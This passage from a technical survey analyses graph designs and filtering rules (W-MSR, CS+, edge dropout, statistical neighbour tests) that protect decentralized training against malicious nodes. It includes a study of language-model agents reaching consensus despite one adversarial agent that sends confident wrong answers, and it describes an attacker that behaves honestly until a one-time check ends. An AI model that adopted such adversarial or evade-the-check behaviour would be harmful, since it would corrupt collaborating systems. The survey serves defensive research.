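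The walks spread quickly through the honest part of the network only if that part has a large spectral gap. Both protocols therefore need honest nodes to be well connected to each other and to have few edges to malicious nodes, which is similar to what robust training requires.

Random edges to strangers destroy the second property. Suppose 1,000 honest people have ten trust links each, and only ten of these links are attack edges. A ten-step random walk from an honest node then has about a 99% chance of staying among honest nodes. If each person adds five random links in a network where half of all identities are fake, this creates about 2,500 new attack edges, and the chance falls to 21%. The limit on accepted fake identities grows in proportion to the number of attack edges, here about 250-fold, so it then offers little protection.

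A network can avoid this conflict by keeping two graphs. It uses the first, made of trust links, to decide who may join, and nodes never add random edges to it. The second is for training, and it connects nodes to partners drawn at random from the admitted members. If each of the ten attack edges lets in ten fake nodes, the network has 100 malicious nodes and 1,000 honest ones, so about 9% of its members are malicious.

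## Designing the graph and removing suspect links

If a network's operators control who may join, they can also choose its edges instead of drawing them at random. Alternatively, they can start from any graph and let nodes cut links to neighbours whose messages look suspicious.

### The fewest edges for maximum robustness

Three common designs give every node the same number of neighbours. A ring gives each node two, and a torus (a grid whose opposite sides are joined) gives it four. In an exponential graph, each node on a circle has an edge to the nodes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps away in both directions.

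*Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* does the opposite and concentrates edges on a few nodes. It aims for the highest possible r-robustness, the property that trimming rules such as W-MSR need. For n nodes, the maximum r is n/2, rounded up. A complete graph reaches this maximum, but so do some graphs with fewer edges.

With nine nodes the maximum is r = 5. One of the minimal graphs has five core nodes, each connected to every other node, and four outer nodes with no edges among themselves. It has 30 edges, 10 within the core and 20 between the core and the outer nodes, compared with 36 for the complete graph.

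This graph is 5-robust. Of any two disjoint sets of nodes, the smaller has at most four members. If that set includes a core node, the node has eight neighbours, at most three of them in the set, so at least five are outside. If it includes only outer nodes, each has five neighbours in the core, all outside the set.

The paper also proves that 29 edges are not enough. Any 5-robust graph of nine nodes must contain six nodes that all share edges with one another, which takes 15 edges. Each of these six has at most three neighbours among the other three nodes, so 5-robustness requires one of those three to have at least five neighbours among the six. The same argument applies to the remaining two nodes once that node is added to the group of six, and then to the last one. Each of the three steps requires at least five new edges, which brings the total to at least 30.

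The table compares the designs for nine nodes. The robustness of the last two graphs and the edge count of the minimal one come from the paper. The other values are new calculations.

| Graph of nine nodes | Edges | Neighbours per node | μ2 | Largest r | Malicious neighbours W-MSR covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 9 | 2 | 0.47 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 18 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Exponential | 27 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
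| Minimal, maximally robust | 30 | 8 in the core, 5 outside | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Complete | 36 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

The exponential graph has the higher μ2 and the minimal graph the higher r, even when both have 30 edges. On nine nodes, the exponential graph has three groups of three, with each node connected to every node outside its group and none inside it. Adding one edge inside each group brings the total from 27 to 30. Its μ2 stays at 6, the highest possible for nine nodes and 30 edges, and its largest r stays at 4. The best 30-edge graph therefore depends on which guarantee the network needs.

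The exponential graph is better for clipping with CS+. With one malicious node, CS+ requires the honest subgraph to have a μ2 above 4. In the exponential graph, μ2 is 5 wherever the malicious node is. In the minimal graph, μ2 is 5 if the malicious node is an outer one, but 4 if it is in the core, which doesn't meet the requirement. If two core nodes of the minimal graph are malicious, μ2 is 3 and b is 2, which violates the general limit of 2b < μ2. W-MSR still guarantees that the honest nodes agree on a value within the range of their starting values, but not that this value is near their average.

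### What the core costs in a large network

Maximum robustness requires a dense graph, however large the network. With 300 nodes, the minimal graph has 33,601 of the 44,850 possible edges, so it still leaves out only about a quarter. Even fewer edges can be left out under the related condition for malicious nodes that must send the same value to all their neighbours. Trimming can then tolerate almost half of the nodes being malicious, but with ten nodes this requires 43 of the 45 possible edges.

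Large networks therefore have to use a lower r. The core design adapts well because c core nodes with edges to every other node make a graph c-robust, as long as c is at most half the number of nodes. The next table gives calculated values for 1,024 nodes and a budget of about 9,700 edges, with a random regular graph for comparison.

| Graph of 1,024 nodes | Edges | Neighbours per node | μ2 | Largest r |
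|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 9,728 | 19 | 4 | 2 |
| Random regular | 9,728 | 19 | About 10.5 | At least 6 |
| Core of nine | 9,171 | 1,023 in the core, 9 outside | 9 | 9 |

The exponential graph does surprisingly badly here. When the nodes are numbered around the circle, only edges of length 1 join odd-numbered nodes to even-numbered ones, because every other power of two is even. Each node therefore has 17 neighbours in its own odd or even half and only two in the other. Honest nodes spread information quickly over this graph, but W-MSR offers no guarantee on it against even one malicious neighbour.

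The core of nine looks best when judged by r, but its core nodes are effectively servers. Each would exchange models with all 1,023 other nodes, creating the bottleneck that decentralized training is meant to avoid. An honest core node is also a neighbour of every malicious node, so a limit on malicious neighbours becomes a limit on the whole network, which for r = 9 is four malicious nodes out of 1,024. An attacker who took over the nine core nodes would leave the other 1,015 with no honest connections.

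With W-MSR, the random regular graph tolerates only two malicious neighbours per node, but the network can contain many more malicious nodes if they are well spread out. The random regular graph seems the better choice for a large network without trusted machines, while a core makes more sense where an operator can protect a few machines especially well.

A minimal graph also has no edges to spare. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* illustrates this with simulations of W-MSR on graphs of nine and ten nodes, with two malicious nodes in each. The malicious nodes sent 100 to some neighbours and −100 to others. The honest nodes agreed on the intact graphs, but failed to agree after the researchers removed a single edge. The researchers chose both the edge and the attack, so the simulations show that losing one edge can prevent agreement, not that it usually does. Connections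 often fail on the open internet, so a designer would want some extra edges there.

### Tests with language-model agents

Lee and colleagues tried these minimal graphs on networks of language models that answer questions together. The agents exchange answers rather than parameters, and no model is trained, so the results are evidence about agreement but not about training.

In each of six rounds, an agent reads its neighbours' answers and scores them for correctness with its own model. It discards up to F of the answers that score below its own, starting with the lowest, and revises its answer using the rest. The graph has to be (F + 1)-robust. Every remaining answer then scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent, and discarding answers can't split the network into parts that no common source reaches. This is much weaker than guaranteeing correct answers,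 because an agent with poor judgement may give a wrong answer a high score.

The main tests used seven agents: four strong models, two weak ones and one adversary that sent wrong answers and claimed full confidence in them. F was 3. The comparison method, CP-WBFT, relies on the confidence senders report. The table shows how often the majority of non-adversarial agents ended with the right answer.

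| Test | Method | Minimal graph | Complete graph | Random graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems) | Own scoring | 72.6% | 74.6% | 73.2% |
| MATH-500 | CP-WBFT | 50.0% | 47.2% | 49.6% |
| AIME 2025 (30 competition problems) | Own scoring | 83.3% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2025 | CP-WBFT | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The filtering method clearly affected the results, while the choice of graph had little effect. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the scores for different graphs differ by at most two problems.

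But the test was unlikely to reveal a difference between the graphs, because all three were 4-robust, the maximum for seven nodes. A seven-node graph needs at least 18 edges to be 4-robust and can have only 21, so the random graph was at most three edges short of complete. A test with nine agents included two graphs that were only 4-robust, and they did about as well as the 5-robust ones, scoring 87% to 90% on 30 problems. Lee and colleagues did not test a graph that violates their condition, so it is unclear how much robustness the agents need.

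### Using suspicious links less often

Another approach is to remove suspect links. If honest nodes cut every link to a malicious neighbour, b would be zero and any connected honest subgraph would be enough, but it is hard to know which links to cut.

GT-PD, the method in *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout*, uses suspicious links less often but never removes them permanently. It builds on gradient tracking, in which each node keeps a running estimate of the network's average gradient and exchanges it along with its parameters.

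For each edge, the method first measures how different the two nodes' parameters were in the previous round:

‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖² / (½(‖xᵢ‖² + ‖xⱼ‖²) + η²),

where η is a constant that prevents division by zero. It does the same for the gradient estimates and adds the two results to get a score S. If S is at most a tolerance S₀, the nodes use the edge. Otherwise they use it with probability

e^(−λ(S − S₀)),

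where a larger λ makes the rule stricter. The two nodes share a random seed, so both skip the edge in the same rounds. Each gives the unused weight to its own value, which leaves the honest average unchanged.

Each half of the score lies between 0 and 4. If η is negligible, a neighbour whose parameters are 10% larger than the node's own adds 0.009, while one that reverses every sign adds 4. An enormous message adds only about 2, because the denominator grows too, so GT-PD also clips every message to a fixed radius.

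With S₀ = 0.5 and λ = 1, a malicious node that reverses the signs of both parameters and gradient estimates scores 8, and its neighbour communicates with it in about one round in 1,800. An honest node whose gradient estimate is the same length as its neighbour's but perpendicular to it scores about 2, so the two communicate in 22% of rounds. Raising λ to 5 shuts out the attacker almost completely, but the honest pair then communicates in only about one round in 1,800.

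Dropping honest edges slows agreement. If the nodes use every edge with the same probability p, the gap between the two largest eigenvalues of the average mixing matrix shrinks to p times its original size. In the paper's tests on handwritten digits, honest nodes used the edges between them only about 13% to 21% of the time, because noise in the gradient estimates kept honest scores high. At that rate, agreement would take five to eight times as long. A higher tolerance S₀ solves this, but nodes then accept messages in every round from an attacker that stays just below it.

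### What edge dropout guarantees

The stronger of the paper's two guarantees assumes that honest nodes never use a link to a malicious one. Their average model then approaches the best possible model, with a remaining error that depends only on noise in the gradients, not on differences between the nodes' data. The proof requires the average loss to be strongly convex, which rules out ordinary neural networks. The guarantee also describes an ideal case, as the paper acknowledges, because the rule above never gives a link a probability of exactly zero.

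In gradient tracking, a malicious message that gets through shifts the average of the gradient estimates. The usual update never corrects this shift, so small shifts add up without limit. A variant called GT-PD-L has each node discard a fraction β of its estimate every round, which limits the total shift but also discards information from honest nodes. If malicious messages can shift the average by at most e per round, the total shift is at most e(1 − β)/β, or 9e for β = 0.1.

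This second guarantee leaves a permanent error, and its limit on the malicious weight δ_max is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so training for 100 times as long cuts the limit to a tenth. According to the paper, this decline comes from the method of proof, and a better proof could probably avoid it. In the paper's MNIST tests, GT-PD-L was up to 4.3 percentage points more accurate than a trimmed mean when attackers kept their messages inconspicuous.

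### Testing neighbours statistically

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, remove suspects permanently, after a single test. Nodes first train for a while with an existing robust rule such as IOS, so that the honest models become similar. Then each node does the following:

1. It splits a reserved part of its data into two halves, computes a gradient on each half and sends both gradients to its neighbours.
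2. It estimates the typical gradient g from the first gradients it has received, using a robust average.
3. It scores each neighbour j by multiplying two deviations, (gⱼ⁽¹⁾ − g) · (gⱼ⁽²⁾ − g), where gⱼ⁽¹⁾ and gⱼ⁽²⁾ are the neighbour's two gradients.
4. It stops listening to the neighbours whose scores are above a threshold.

If a neighbour's data come from the same source as everyone else's, the deviations of its two gradients are independent noise, so their product is as likely to be negative as positive. If the data come from a different source, both gradients deviate in the same direction and the product is large and positive.

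The node also uses the negative scores to set the threshold, r. Since honest scores are symmetric, the number of scores below −r is a good estimate of how many honest scores lie above r. The node picks the lowest r at which this estimate is at most a fraction α of all scores above r. For example, suppose six honest neighbours score −3, −2, −1, 1, 1.5 and 4, five malicious ones score 9, 10, 12, 14 and 20, and α is 0.2. The lowest r that qualifies is 2, where one score is below −r and six are above r, a ratio of 0.17. The node therefore drops all five malicious neighbours and the honest one that scored 4.

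Since node i may stop accepting messages from j while j still accepts messages from i, the remaining graph is directed, and some honest nodes influence the average more than others. The method estimates each node's influence and divides that node's gradient steps by the estimate. Zhang and colleagues prove, without assuming convex losses, that if every malicious link is gone and the honest nodes can still reach one another, training is as fast as without attackers, up to constant factors, and has no permanent error.

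### How reliable the test is

The tests used random graphs of 150 nodes, 20% of them malicious, in which each pair of nodes was linked with probability 0.5. Every node had the same mix of labels. On MNIST, the method found all malicious neighbours under three attacks and reached about 97% accuracy. The gain over using the robust rule alone varied widely. When malicious nodes sent the reverse of the average honest gradient, removing links raised accuracy with the IOS rule from 11% to 97%, but the BALANCE rule already reached 97% without removals.

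Between 4% and 40% of the neighbours removed on MNIST were honest, but this did little harm because the graph was so dense. A node had about 15 malicious and 60 honest neighbours on average, so even at 40% it lost only about ten honest ones.

On sparse graphs, mistakes like these could be serious. Suppose a node has only honest neighbours, with independent scores that are equally likely to be positive or negative. The rule removes every neighbour whose score exceeds the absolute value of the most negative score, so half the time it removes at least one. On a ring of ten nodes with no attackers, a node would lose both neighbours a quarter of the time, so on average two or three of the ten would receive nothing from the others.

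Zhang and colleagues prove that the honest nodes probably stay connected, but only for very large random graphs. When a node has few malicious neighbours, the proven limit on mistaken removals is 2(ln m)³ for m nodes. With 150 nodes this is about 250, more than three times the number of neighbours a node has at an edge probability of 0.5. At that probability, the theorem starts to apply at about 4,900 nodes, each with about 2,450 neighbours.

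A more serious weakness is that the nodes run the test only once and then go back to plain averaging. A malicious node could send correct gradients until the test is over and take control of its neighbours afterwards. The theory doesn't cover this attack because it defines a malicious node as one whose data come from a different source, which is narrower than the standard threat model. The method would be safer if nodes kept using a robust rule after the test, but the proof of exact convergence would no longer apply as it stands.

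### Honest nodes with unusual data

Both methods treat difference as a sign of malice, so they put honest nodes with unusual data at risk. In the dumbbell experiment of He and colleagues, where the two groups had different digits, the statistical test would almost certainly remove the link between them and permanently split the honest network. Zhang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that all honest data come from the same source. Edge dropout would keep the link but rarely use it, even though the groups need it to reach agreement.

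Losing such edges matters much more than losing others. In the earlier example of two groups of ten honest nodes, with three cross edges per node and one malicious node connected to everyone, CS+ meets its condition because μ2 is 6. If nodes mistakenly cut ten of the 30 cross edges but keep their links to the malicious node, μ2 is at most 4 and the guarantee no longer holds. Cutting ten edges inside the groups instead would do far less damage. If every honest node cut its link to the malicious one, one remaining cross edge would be enough for the groups to agree eventually.

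A better score can't fully solve this, because a malicious node can perfectly imitate an honest link to a group with different data, as He and colleagues showed in their impossibility proof. Outside information could help tell the two apart, for example if an operator has checked who runs the machines at both ends of the few edges that connect different groups.

### Changing the algorithm instead of the graph

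Designers can also keep a sparse graph and use an algorithm that copes with it better. Gradient tracking is one candidate because it can remove the error caused by differences between participants' data. But the proofs for GT-PD still depend heavily on connectivity.

The proven step size is roughly proportional to γ² if nodes use all honest edges and γ is small. It is about 60 times smaller for the dumbbell with one connecting edge (γ = 0.0154) than for a ring of ten (γ = 0.127), and training slows down accordingly. Small steps also worsen the proven error bound when malicious messages get through. One part of the bound grows with 1/(step size)², because the pushes from malicious nodes stay the same size while honest progress per round shrinks. Halving γ can multiply this part by 16, whereas the proven residual for ClippedGossip only quadruples.

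These are upper bounds, so actual errors may grow more slowly, but the bounds give no reason to expect gradient tracking to compensate for a badly connected honest subgraph while attackers remain active. The general limit applies to every algorithm, because any guarantee based only on μ2 and b requires 2b < μ2.
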